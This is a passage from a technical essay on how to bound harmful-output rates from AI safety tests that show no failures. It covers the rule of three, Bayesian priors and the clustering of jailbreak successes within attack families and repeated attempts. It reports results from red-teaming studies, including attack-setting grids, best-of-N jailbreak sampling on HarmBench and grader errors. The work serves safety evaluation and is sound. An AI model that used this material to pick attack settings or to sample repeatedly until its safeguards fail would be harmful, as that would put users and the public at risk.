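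Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the corresponding problem for future uses. If a tester is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, their result gives at least a 72% chance that another 3,000 prompts will all pass. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% at a rate of about 1 in 2,900. A much higher rate would cause more failures later, but the clean test has almost ruled it out. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

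The method still needs good evidence for the initial belief. Software assessors can use a program's record elsewhere, analyses of its code and the quality of its development process. A language model's developer may have records from earlier models, but it isn't clear how well they apply to a new one. The tests must also resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as likely in testing as in operation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies related methods to language models, but assumes that the outcomes of tasks are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results.

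### Comparing two failure rates

A tester can also report the evidence and leave the prior to the reader. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), Browne and Eddings suggested alternatives to Winkler's approach. Eddings proposed listing every failure rate at which the observed result is at least 1/k times as likely as it is at the best-fitting rate. For a clean result, the usual 95% bound corresponds to k = 20. Winkler agreed that the evidence was worth reporting, but replied that people usually have to make decisions, which require a prior.

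Kaur applies this kind of comparison to AI safety tests. Take a higher failure rate p_u, which would be unacceptable, and a lower rate p_s, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio after a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n,

and multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by Λ gives the posterior odds. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit changes the odds by a factor of two. The table gives the results for 520 prompts when the lower rate is half the higher one.

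| Higher rate | Evidence from a clean result | Probability of the lower rate, starting from 50% | Evidence from exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits | 93% | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits | 79% | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 bits | 56% | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 bits | 51% | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

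A clean result on a test of 520 prompts helps a lot in distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200. It barely helps in distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000, because the test would nearly always be clean at either of those rates.

A single failure is twice as likely per prompt at the higher rate, which is worth one bit, but the other 519 prompts passed, which favours the lower rate. With r = p_s/p_u, one failure and a clean result carry equally strong evidence when

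p_u ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)].

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and above it the clean result is stronger. Kaur uses this to argue that clean results can be strong evidence, but the comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because above 2.67 in 1,000 one failure also favours the lower rate. A model with the higher rate should have produced more failures. At 1 in 100, the tester would expect about five. The two results favour different rates, with the clean result stronger, only between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

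If the tester finds even one failure and can reproduce it, the model is almost certainly capable of giving that harmful output, whereas a clean result barely changes the probability that it is.

Kaur extends the formula to whole red-teaming campaigns by replacing p_u and p_s with the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and an acceptable one. If these chances are, for illustration, 90% and 10%, one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence. That is about as much as 4,400 clean prompts provide when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable model's is 1 in 2,000. If the chances were 90% for both models, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. A tester therefore needs to know how often the campaign succeeds against each kind of model, and Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unsafe models on a model known to have the harmful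 capability.

### How the costs of error set the evidence required

How strong must the evidence be before a developer deploys the model? In Kaur's rule, L is the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Deployment has the lower expected cost when

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, Λ must be 0.01 or less. When the lower rate is half the higher one, this takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that when harms are rare enough, developers need evidence other than clean tests. Even 100,000 clean prompts couldn't double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

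The prior still matters a lot. A developer who starts at 100 to 1 in favour of the model being acceptable gets a threshold of 1, and could deploy it without any test. The losses are also hard to interpret when the failure rates are close. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 causes only twice as many failures as one that fails on 1 in 20,000, so it's hard to see why deploying the first should be 100 times as bad as a delay while deploying the second isn't bad at all.

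### How much depends on the two rates and on independence

Kaur's pessimism about rare harms doesn't depend much on using a halved rate as the alternative. Even if the alternative is a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts provide only 0.075 bits of evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, about twice the figure in the table. The choice of the higher rate matters much more. The same 520 prompts provide about 7.5 bits in favour of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100, enough to turn even odds into 177 to 1. A developer could truthfully report either number, so a single likelihood ratio means little without the two rates it compares. Reporting (1 − p)^n for a range of rates would let readers make their own comparisons.

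The calculation also assumes that the trials are approximately independent, as Kaur acknowledges. With 3,000 independent prompts, a clean result provides about 22 bits of evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 200 over one of 1 in 100. If the prompts come from 30 templates, each of which either always elicits a harmful output or never does, the same result provides about 0.2 bits.

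## When do differences between prompts break the bound?

A model may refuse one harmful request every time and comply with another on one try in ten. The 3/n bound still holds if the tester draws every prompt independently, or sends a fixed list of prompts whose outcomes are independent. But the bound can be far too low if the tester picks a few families of prompts and sends many from each.

A model that fails 10% of the time on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest has an overall failure rate of 0.1%. The rule of three gives the same figure as the 95% upper bound after 3,000 prompts with no failures. If the rule holds for this model, at most about 5% of 3,000-prompt tests should show no failures.

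### Prompts drawn independently

Suppose the tester draws each of the 3,000 prompts at random from the whole population. Each draw has a 1% chance of picking a weak prompt, which has a 10% chance of producing a failure. Every draw therefore has the same 0.1% chance of a failure, even though the prompts differ. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.999^3000, or 5.0%.

The same is true of any mixture of prompts. The generating function for a single prompt is linear in its failure rate, so averaging over the random draw of a prompt replaces that rate with its mean. The number of failures is then exactly binomial at the average rate, however much failure rates differ between prompts. A population in which 0.1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do gives the same distribution as one in which every prompt fails 0.1% of the time.

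This holds only if the tester asks for one answer per prompt. A second answer to the same prompt isn't independent of the first. If the first answer was a failure, the prompt must be weak, and the second answer has a 10% chance of failing instead of 0.1%.

### A fixed list of prompts

Many safety tests use the same list of prompts every time, so only the model's answers vary from one test to the next. If the outcomes are independent and prompt i has failure rate p_i, the chance of a clean result is

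P(K = 0) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

The geometric mean of a set of positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. Applying this to the factors 1 − p_i gives

P(K = 0) ≤ (1 − p̄)^n ≤ exp(−np̄),

where p̄ is the average failure rate over the list. Unequal rates can therefore only make a clean result less likely, and the usual bound is conservative. If exactly 30 of the 3,000 prompts are weak, a clean result has a chance of 0.9^30, or 4.2%. If the same average came from three prompts that always fail, a clean result would be impossible.

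The chance of a clean result was 5.0% for independent draws, compared with 4.2% for a list with exactly 30 weak prompts, because the number of weak prompts varies when draws are independent. The tester will draw 30 on average, but may draw 20, which gives a 12% chance of a clean result, or 40, which gives 1.5%. The average of those two chances is nearly 7%, well above 4.2%. Averaging over every possible number of weak prompts, weighted by how likely each number is, gives exactly the binomial figure.

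Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved a more general result. Among sets of independent trials with the same expected number of successes, the average of any strictly convex function of the count (one whose graph curves upward) is largest when all the trials have equal rates. For s between 0 and 1, s^K is such a function, so the result covers the whole generating function, not just its value at zero. A tester whose grader catches each harmful output with the same probability d can therefore still use 3/(nd) to bound the average rate of harmful outputs on the list.

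The bound after a single failure also still holds when failure rates differ between prompts. *The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives Hoeffding's inequality for the chance of k or fewer failures, which applies when k is at most np̄ − 1, where np̄ is the expected number of failures. For one failure, the expected number must therefore be at least 2, and the bound corresponds to 4.74.

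It may seem odd that unequal rates make the count more predictable. Tang and Tang give its variance as

np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)²,

so any differences between the rates reduce it. With 30 weak prompts, the variance is 2.70, compared with 3.00 if every prompt had the average rate. In the extreme case, where each prompt always fails or never does, the count is the same every time. Tang and Tang compare this to survey sampling, where taking people from different communities is better than taking them all from the same group.

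The Poisson formula also works for unequal rates. *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Le Cam, 1960) showed that it misstates the probability of any set of counts by at most Σp_i². *Approximating dependent rare events* (Chen and Röllin, 2013) gives a tighter limit, Σp_i² divided by np̄, when the expected number of failures np̄ is above one. For 3,000 prompts that each fail 0.1% of the time, this limit is 0.1 percentage points. For 30 prompts that each fail 10% of the time, it is 10 percentage points, although the actual error in the probability of a clean result is only 0.7 points. A tester who only wants an upper bound can ignore these limits, because exp(−np̄) is never below the true chance of a clean result.

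### What a fixed list measures

The bound from a fixed list applies to the average failure rate on that list. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each prompt's failure rate p_i is either 0 or 1. A test with no failures then shows that the average is exactly zero, so the tester doesn't need a bound for the list, and any uncertainty is about prompts that aren't on it.

The average also gives every prompt equal weight, which may not match how people use the model. Suppose a list has 300 prompts for each of ten hazards, but one hazard accounts for half of the harmful requests in real use. A clean result limits the expected number of failures on the list to three. In the worst case, all three belong to the common hazard, whose failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The failure rate in real use would be 0.5%, five times the list's bound of 0.1%.

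### Families drawn before prompts

Now suppose the tester picks 30 jailbreak templates at random and puts 100 requests into each. Suppose also that 1% of templates are vulnerable, and that a request produces a failure 10% of the time in a vulnerable template and never in the others. A prompt drawn at random from the whole population still has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure.

With 30 templates, there is a 74% chance that none is vulnerable, since 0.99^30 = 0.74. If one is vulnerable, the tester will almost certainly see a failure, because the chance that all 100 of its prompts pass when each fails 10% of the time is about 1 in 38,000. The chance of seeing no failures is therefore 74%, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent.

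More generally, if a share v of families is vulnerable and each prompt in them fails with probability q, a test of F families with m prompts each has no failures with probability

P(K = 0) = [1 − v + v(1 − q)^m]^F.

The table shows the effect of dividing 3,000 prompts in different ways.

| Families | Prompts per family | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 600 | 5 | 8.5% |
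| 300 | 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 30 | 38% |
| 30 | 100 | 74% |
| 10 | 300 | 90% |

Sending more prompts from the same families makes the problem worse. If the tester put 1,000 requests into each of the 30 templates, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.01% for 30,000 clean prompts. The test would still have a 74% chance of a clean result, and the reported bound would then be a tenth of the true failure rate.

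How much trouble using templates causes depends on how concentrated the failures are. In the next table, the failure rate is always 0.1% and the test always has 30 families of 100 prompts.

| Share of families that are vulnerable | Failure rate within them | If one prompt fails, other failures expected in its family | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 5.8% |
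| 10% | 1% | 1 | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.9 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 99 | 97% |

The rule of three is nearly right if one failure in a family would usually be the only one, but badly wrong if it would usually come with many others. A tester with a clean result can't tell which case applies, because there are no failures to check for clustering.

A single test can contain more than one kind of family. If the tester puts the same 100 requests into all 30 templates, the 30 prompts that share a request also form a family. Suppose the weakness lies in the requests, so that 1% of them produce a failure 10% of the time in any template. The test then has 100 families of 30 prompts and a 38% chance of a clean result.

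Several answers to the same prompt also form a family. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers collected five answers to each of 328 prompts. For four of the prompts, they judged an answer to be more harmful than a standard refusal. In one of those cases, about half of the answers had the problem. Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the total number of harmful answers, so readers can't work out the failure rate per answer.

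If none of the 328 prompts had produced a harmful answer, the rule of three would have given a bound of 0.91% counting prompts, or 0.18% counting all 1,640 answers. The 0.18% bound assumes that answers to the same prompt are independent. The 0.91% bound holds without that assumption, and it also bounds the failure rate per answer, because the chance that a single answer is harmful can't exceed the chance that at least one of five is.

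### Why a varying rate makes clean results more common

Let Λ be the expected number of failures given the families that the tester happened to pick. In the example with 30 templates, Λ is 0 if none is vulnerable, 10 if one is, and 20 if two are. Its average over many tests is 3. Once the tester has picked the families, the chance of a clean result is about exp(−Λ), so the chance before picking them is

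P(K = 0) = E[exp(−Λ)] ≥ exp(−E[Λ]).

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. If Λ is 0 in half of all tests and 6 in the other half, its average is 3. Tests with Λ = 0 are always clean and tests with Λ = 6 almost never are, so the overall chance of a clean result is 50%. If Λ were always 3, the chance would be 5%.

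*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)* collected three answers to each prompt from several models, and about 14.4% of the answers were failures. If every prompt-model pair had this failure rate, 63% of the pairs would have shown no failures. The actual figure was 81.7%, because a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the failures.

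Kaur writes that any positive correlation within families raises the chance of a clean result. Jensen's inequality proves this when prompts in a family share a failure rate that varies between families, but other kinds of positive correlation can lower the chance. Suppose that exactly one of three prompts fails in 72% of tests, all three fail in 26%, and none fails in 2%. Each prompt fails half the time. Any two fail together in 26% of tests, compared with 25% if they were independent, so the correlation is positive. But the chance of a clean result is only 2%, compared with 12.5% for independent prompts. There is no obvious reason to expect jailbreak families to behave like this.

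### The negative binomial distribution

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how Λ varies. Statisticians often give Λ a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, because it leads to a simple formula. With mean μ and shape k, its density is

f(λ) = (k/μ)^k λ^(k−1) exp(−kλ/μ) / Γ(k),

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A smaller k means that Λ varies more, since its standard deviation is μ/√k.

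To find the chance of a clean result, multiply the density by exp(−λ) and integrate over λ. The exponent becomes −λ(k/μ + 1), and the integral of λ^(k−1) exp(−aλ) is Γ(k)/a^k. Therefore

P(K = 0) = (k/μ)^k / (k/μ + 1)^k = (1 + μ/k)^(−k).

This is the probability of a zero count under the negative binomial distribution. The Society of Actuaries writes it as (1 + β)^(−r), with r = k and β = μ/k. It gives the variance as rβ(1 + β), which equals μ + μ²/k. A Poisson count with the same mean has variance μ, so μ²/k measures the overdispersion.

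Setting the chance of a clean result to 5% gives

upper bound on μ = k(20^(1/k) − 1).

As k grows, this approaches ln 20, the 3.0 in the rule of three.

| k | Standard deviation of Λ, relative to its mean | Chance of a clean result when μ = 3 | Upper bound on μ | Bound on the failure rate, 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 0% | 5.0% | 3.0 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 32% | 7.3% | 3.5 | 0.12% |
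| 5 | 45% | 9.5% | 4.1 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 71% | 16% | 6.9 | 0.23% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 19 | 0.63% |
| 0.5 | 141% | 38% | 199.5 | 6.7% |

Moderate variation between prompts has little effect on the bound, which at k = 5 is only about a third higher than the rule of three gives. The bound rises very quickly as k falls below 2, and halving k from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by more than ten.

### More families raise k, but more prompts per family don't

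The generating function shows what a tester can do to increase k. Suppose the number of failures in each family follows a negative binomial distribution with shape r and generating function [1 − β(s − 1)]^(−r). For F independent families, the functions multiply:

G(s) = [1 − β(s − 1)]^(−Fr).

The total is also negative binomial, with k = Fr, so doubling the number of families doubles k. Sending more prompts from each family raises the expected number of failures, and therefore β, but leaves r and k unchanged.

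For example, when r = 0.1, ten families give k = 1 and an upper bound of 19/n on the failure rate, while 100 families give k = 10 and a bound of 3.5/n. For 3,000 clean prompts, these bounds are 0.63% and 0.12%. With 3,000 clean prompts from each of ten families, the bound falls to 0.063%, still more than six times the rule-of-three bound for 30,000 prompts.

The last figure is lower only because the gamma distribution gives every family some chance of failing. Even a fairly resistant family should eventually produce a failure if the tester sends enough prompts. In the example with 30 templates, 99% of families never fail, so extra prompts stop helping once the tester has sent enough to expose any vulnerable family.

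Matching the variance doesn't remove this difference. In that example, the number of failures has a mean of 3 and a variance of about 32. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance has k = 0.31 and gives a clean result 48% of the time, compared with 74% in the example, so a tester who assumed it would still underestimate how often clean results occur. The gamma distribution also allows failure rates above 1, which the related beta-binomial distribution avoids.

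### Failures that arrive in clumps

Chen and Röllin give earthquakes as an example of events that come in clumps, since a large one often sets off several more. Aldous's *Probability Approximations via the Poisson Clumping Heuristic* (1988) applies this idea to many kinds of rare event. The clumps are roughly independent of one another and their number is roughly Poisson, even though the number of events isn't.

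In a safety test, a clump consists of all the failures in one family. Let ν be the expected number of clumps, and let H(s) be the generating function of the number of failures in a clump. If clumps follow a Poisson distribution and their sizes are independent, the total number of failures has a compound Poisson distribution, with generating function

G(s) = exp(ν(H(s) − 1)).

Every clump contains at least one failure, so H(0) = 0 and

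P(K = 0) = exp(−ν).

The sizes of the clumps have no effect on the chance of a clean result. The test can therefore only show that ν is at most 3. The expected number of failures is ν times the mean clump size c, which gives

upper bound on the failure rate = 3c/n.

In the example with 30 templates, a vulnerable template produces ten failures on average, so the bound is (3 × 10)/3,000, or 1%. The exact calculation gives nearly the same bound, 0.95%. That is the failure rate if 9.5% of templates are vulnerable, in which case there would be a 5% chance of observing no failures.

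Chen and Röllin illustrate clumps with runs of heads in tosses of a fair coin. Ten heads in a row can start at any of 1,000 positions. The expected number of positions where this happens is 0.98, so the simple Poisson formula gives a 38% chance of finding none. But a run of eleven heads contains two such positions, and a run of twelve contains three. Counting each run once halves the expected number to 0.49 and raises the estimated chance of finding none to 61%. Their formula for the error shows that this figure is correct to within 0.6 percentage points.

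The negative binomial distribution is a compound Poisson distribution whose clump sizes follow the logarithmic distribution. At k = 1, the upper bound on the expected count is 19 failures, or about three clumps averaging 6.3 failures each.

### Checking whether clumps matter

Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, give a limit on the error from treating dependent events as independent. For each prompt, the tester chooses a neighbourhood, the group of prompts whose outcomes may depend on it. If the expected number of failures is μ, the true chance of a clean result differs from exp(−μ) by at most

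(b₁ + b₂ + b₃)(1 − exp(−μ))/μ.

The term b₁ is the sum of the products of the failure rates for each prompt paired with every prompt in its neighbourhood, including itself. The term b₂ is the sum of the probabilities that both prompts fail, for each prompt paired with every other prompt in its neighbourhood. The last term, b₃, measures a prompt's dependence on prompts outside its neighbourhood. It is zero if the neighbourhoods are whole families and the families are independent.

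With 30 templates and 100 prompts in each, b₁ is 0.3 and b₂ is 29.7. The limit on the error is 9.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Almost all of that limit comes from b₂. Dividing b₂ by μ gives 9.9, the expected number of other failures in a family when one prompt fails.

The tester can fix this by counting families with at least one failure instead of counting failures, since both counts are zero in exactly the same tests. The expected number of such families is 0.3, each family is its own neighbourhood, and the error is at most 0.3 percentage points. The Poisson formula now gives exp(−0.3), or 74.1%, compared with the exact 74.0%.

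The mean clump size is harder to choose, because it depends on the test as well as the model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery (2026)* tested a small Qwen model on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. With five answers per prompt, ten failures came from four prompts, an average of 2.5 per clump. With 25 answers per prompt, 46 failures came from six prompts, an average of 7.7. A tester who used the first average to interpret a clean result from the longer test would get a bound that was much too low.

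A clump can't be larger than its family, so with m prompts per family, 3c/n is at most 3m/n. This equals 3/F, where F is the number of families. For 30 families, it is 1 in 10, the same as the earlier worst case.

### The tested families and the population they came from

Suppose a developer tests 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, observes no harmful output, and reports an upper bound of 0.1%. A critic objects that the developer has only 30 observations. The developer replies that, within each template, the outcome of one prompt doesn't affect the outcome of another. Both can be right because they mean different failure rates.

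The developer's bound applies to the average failure rate, p̄, across the 30 templates tested. Once the templates are fixed, the test is like a fixed list of prompts with unequal failure rates. If the outcomes are then independent, the chance of observing no failures is at most exp(−np̄). The bound of 3/n on p̄ therefore holds with 95% confidence, however much the templates differ.

The critic is concerned with the population the templates came from. If 5% of those templates are vulnerable, and prompts in them fail 10% of the time, the population failure rate is 0.5%. A test of 30 templates still has a 21% chance of producing no failures. In nearly all such tests, none of the 30 templates is vulnerable, so their average failure rate is zero and the developer's bound of 0.1% is correct for those templates. But the population rate is five times that bound.

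The choice of requests matters in the same way. If the developer draws 100 new requests at random for each template, the bound covers all the requests that could go into those 30 templates. If the same 100 requests go into every template, the requests are fixed too, and the bound covers only the 3,000 combinations in the test.

A developer who wants to know whether a model resists 30 published templates can therefore use the 3/n bound for those templates. To estimate how often the model would fail on other templates of the same kind, the developer would learn more from 3,000 templates with one request each than from 30 templates with 100 requests each.

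## How strongly do harmful outputs cluster in practice?

Clustering can't be measured in a test with no failures, so the evidence has to come from tests in which some attacks worked. Researchers have published such data for two kinds of family: prompts that share an attack, and repeated attempts at the same harmful request. Failures cluster in both, often strongly. But nearly all the data come from small or older models, and most of those models failed far more often than 1 time in 1,000.

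The standard measure is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. If families have failure rates p_j with average p̄, then

ρ = Var(p_j) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

It is 0 if every family has the same failure rate, and 1 if each family either always fails or never does. When one prompt in a family fails, the chance that another prompt in that family also fails is

p̄ + ρ(1 − p̄).

### Thirty-six settings of one attack

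In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested six values for each of two parameters of an attack called bijection learning. For each of the 36 combinations, they collected one answer to each of the same 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 81% across the combinations and averaged 15.9%.

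Their published grid provides enough data to calculate the correlation, ρ. After subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce with 100 prompts per setting, the variance of the failure rates is 0.057, so ρ is 0.057/(0.159 × 0.841), or about 0.43. The design effect for families of c prompts is 1 + (c − 1)ρ, or about 43 with c = 100. The 3,600 answers therefore estimate the average failure rate over settings like these only about as precisely as 80 independent answers would.

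Fifteen of the settings produced no failures. Together they contain 1,500 prompts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, about an eightieth of the grid's average. These settings were picked with hindsight, but a tester could easily have run exactly this set by restricting one parameter to its three lowest values and skipping the lowest value of the other.

The same calculation for all three models in the study gives:

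| Model | Average failure rate | Settings with no failures | ρ | If one prompt fails, chance that another in its setting does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 15 of 36 | 0.43 | 52% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 24 of 36 | 0.32 | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 24 of 36 | 0.08 | 10% |

Llama-3.1-8B has by far the lowest correlation, but a test with no failures would mislead a tester more often on this model than on Mistral-7B. Suppose the tester picks three of the 36 settings at random and runs all 100 requests in each. On Llama-3.1-8B, this test has a 28% chance of producing no failures, and the tester would then report a bound of 1% when the average failure rate is 2.7%. With 300 independent prompts, the chance of no failures would be 0.03%. On Mistral-7B, the same three-setting test would produce no failures only 6% of the time, because fewer of its settings are free of failures.

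The correlation depends heavily on which settings the researchers included. On Mistral-7B, six settings that share one parameter value account for 69% of the failures. Without those six, the average failure rate falls to 6.0% and ρ falls to about 0.12. The 36 settings are not a random sample of the attacks that users might try, so the correlation of 0.43 applies to this grid, not to jailbreaks in general.

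Some families differ little. In the same study, the researchers ran another attack, PAIR, with three templates. With up to three rounds of refinement, the failure rates on Mistral-7B were 53%, 55% and 69%, which gives a ρ of no more than about 0.02. Three templates are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the example shows that templates don't always produce strong clustering.

### The same requests in every setting

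Each request appears in all 36 settings, so the grid also contains a second kind of family. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal report "union coverage", the share of requests that produced a failure in at least one setting. It was 100% for Mistral-7B, 85% for Qwen3-0.6B and 43% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the single setting that produced the most failures for each model, the shares were 81%, 52% and 17%. A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B only in that setting would have missed more than half of the vulnerable requests.

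Even so, the failures overlapped more than chance predicts. If the failures in each setting had fallen on random requests, they would have covered about 64 of the 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B instead of 43, and 96 on Qwen3-0.6B instead of 85. Some requests were evidently more likely to produce failures in several settings, so when a tester reuses a list of requests, failures cluster by request as well as by attack.

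### Eight attacks and three graders

Settings of one attack may resemble each other more or less than different attacks do. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on the same 50 requests, which allows a rough comparison. On Llama 2-7B, their results give a ρ of about 0.4 with either the refusal-phrase grader or the fine-tuned classifier, but about 0.1 with the Qwen3 grader. With the Qwen3 grader, three of the eight attacks produced no failures in 150 cases. The rule of three would give a bound of 2% for those cases, while the average failure rate over all eight attacks was 10%. Some of the variation between attacks is probably due to their different numbers of attempts.

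A grader can create clustering by making the same mistake throughout a family. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, the search for refusal phrases counted 144 failures in 150 cases, while the Qwen3 grader counted four. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal phrase, so the search flags them, and almost the whole family appears to fail.

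The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 90 prompts from several models. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate was 1.3% counting only harmful answers, 1.7% counting other non-refusals too, and 7.8% counting incoherent text as well. Broadwater treats the answers as independent but warns that this may understate the uncertainty.

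### Repeated attempts at one request

The most detailed data on clustering by request come from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran three attacks against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, and used two graders. For each of the twelve combinations, they fitted a beta distribution to the requests' failure rates. This is a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two attempts at the same request is

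ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

The table gives the values implied by the six fits that used HarmBench's own classifier as the grader.

| Attack and model | α | β | Average failure rate | ρ | Chance of a failure after one earlier failure on the same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.63 | 73% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 68% | 0.32 | 78% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 0.28 | 39% |
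| Text augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 0.06 | 11% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 0.17 | 34% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 5.55 | 10% | 0.14 | 23% |

Feng and colleagues write that common attacks often have α below 1 and β below 2, which would put ρ above 0.25. Only two of their twelve fits meet both conditions, although six have ρ above 0.25. The choice of grader changed ρ by at most 0.04 for any attack and model.

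The beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the twelve cases. They suggest the other three had too many requests that almost always or almost never produced a failure. They also describe a version of the statistical model in which some requests can never produce a failure, as might happen if a filter always blocks them.

### Why the chance of no failure falls so slowly

For a single request with failure rate θ, the chance that N independent attempts all pass is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. Averaged over requests whose rates follow a beta distribution, it becomes

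P(no failure in N attempts) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. The average falls only as a power of N because the remaining requests get harder. After N attempts, most requests with a rate well above 1/N have failed, and most with a rate well below 1/N haven't. The share still without a failure is therefore roughly the share with rates below 1/N. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to θ^(α−1), so that share is proportional to N^(−α).

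For text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini, with a language model as the grader, the fit has α = 0.31 and β = 2.10. With these values, making ten times as many attempts only about halves the share of requests that have never failed. The formula gives 29% after 100 attempts and 14% after 1,000, where the measured share was 11%. If every request had the average failure rate of 13%, only about one in a million would get through 100 attempts without a failure.

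*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of failure rates near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1). The paper checks this against earlier jailbreak data on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, again using 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance of no failure fell exponentially, and for most models the average followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request eventually produced a failure within the permitted attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the decline.

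Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the decline follows an exact power law. Biroli models the requests' failure rates with a lognormal distribution, which has fewer extremely low rates than a beta distribution, so the exponent rises slowly as N grows. Both distributions predict a much slower decline than independent attempts would give. Biroli also shows how much clustering can vary between related language models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a request one standard deviation above the typical level of vulnerability had 5.8 times the typical failure rate, compared with only 1.7 times on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

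### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their model by using 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their best method multiplies the share with no failures after 100 attempts by (100/1,000)^α to estimate the share with none after 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

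The simpler method assumes that each request's true failure rate equals the share of its attempts that failed. It therefore predicts that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail. For text augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B, with the language-model grader, it predicted that 65% of requests would fail within 1,000 attempts. The actual share was 88%, and the beta method predicted 89%.

The prediction uses the requests that have failed to estimate how many of the others are likely to fail later. If no request fails in the first 100 attempts, there are no failures from which to estimate α.

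### Many requests but few attacks

Clustering by request is a smaller problem for a test with no observed failures than these correlations suggest, because testers usually include many requests. At low failure rates, a beta distribution closely resembles a gamma distribution with shape α. With 159 requests and α = 0.5, k in the negative binomial formula is about 80, and the upper bound is 3.05/n instead of 3.00/n. This calculation assumes that α stays near 0.5 when failures are much rarer, and that the requests resemble a random sample of those the tester cares about.

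The Llama-3.1-8B grid gives a similar shape for attack settings, about 0.37, but few tests cover 159 attacks. A test with three settings would have a k of about 1.1 and a bound of about 16/n. Two tests with equally strong clustering can therefore need very different corrections if they include different numbers of families.

### When failures are rare

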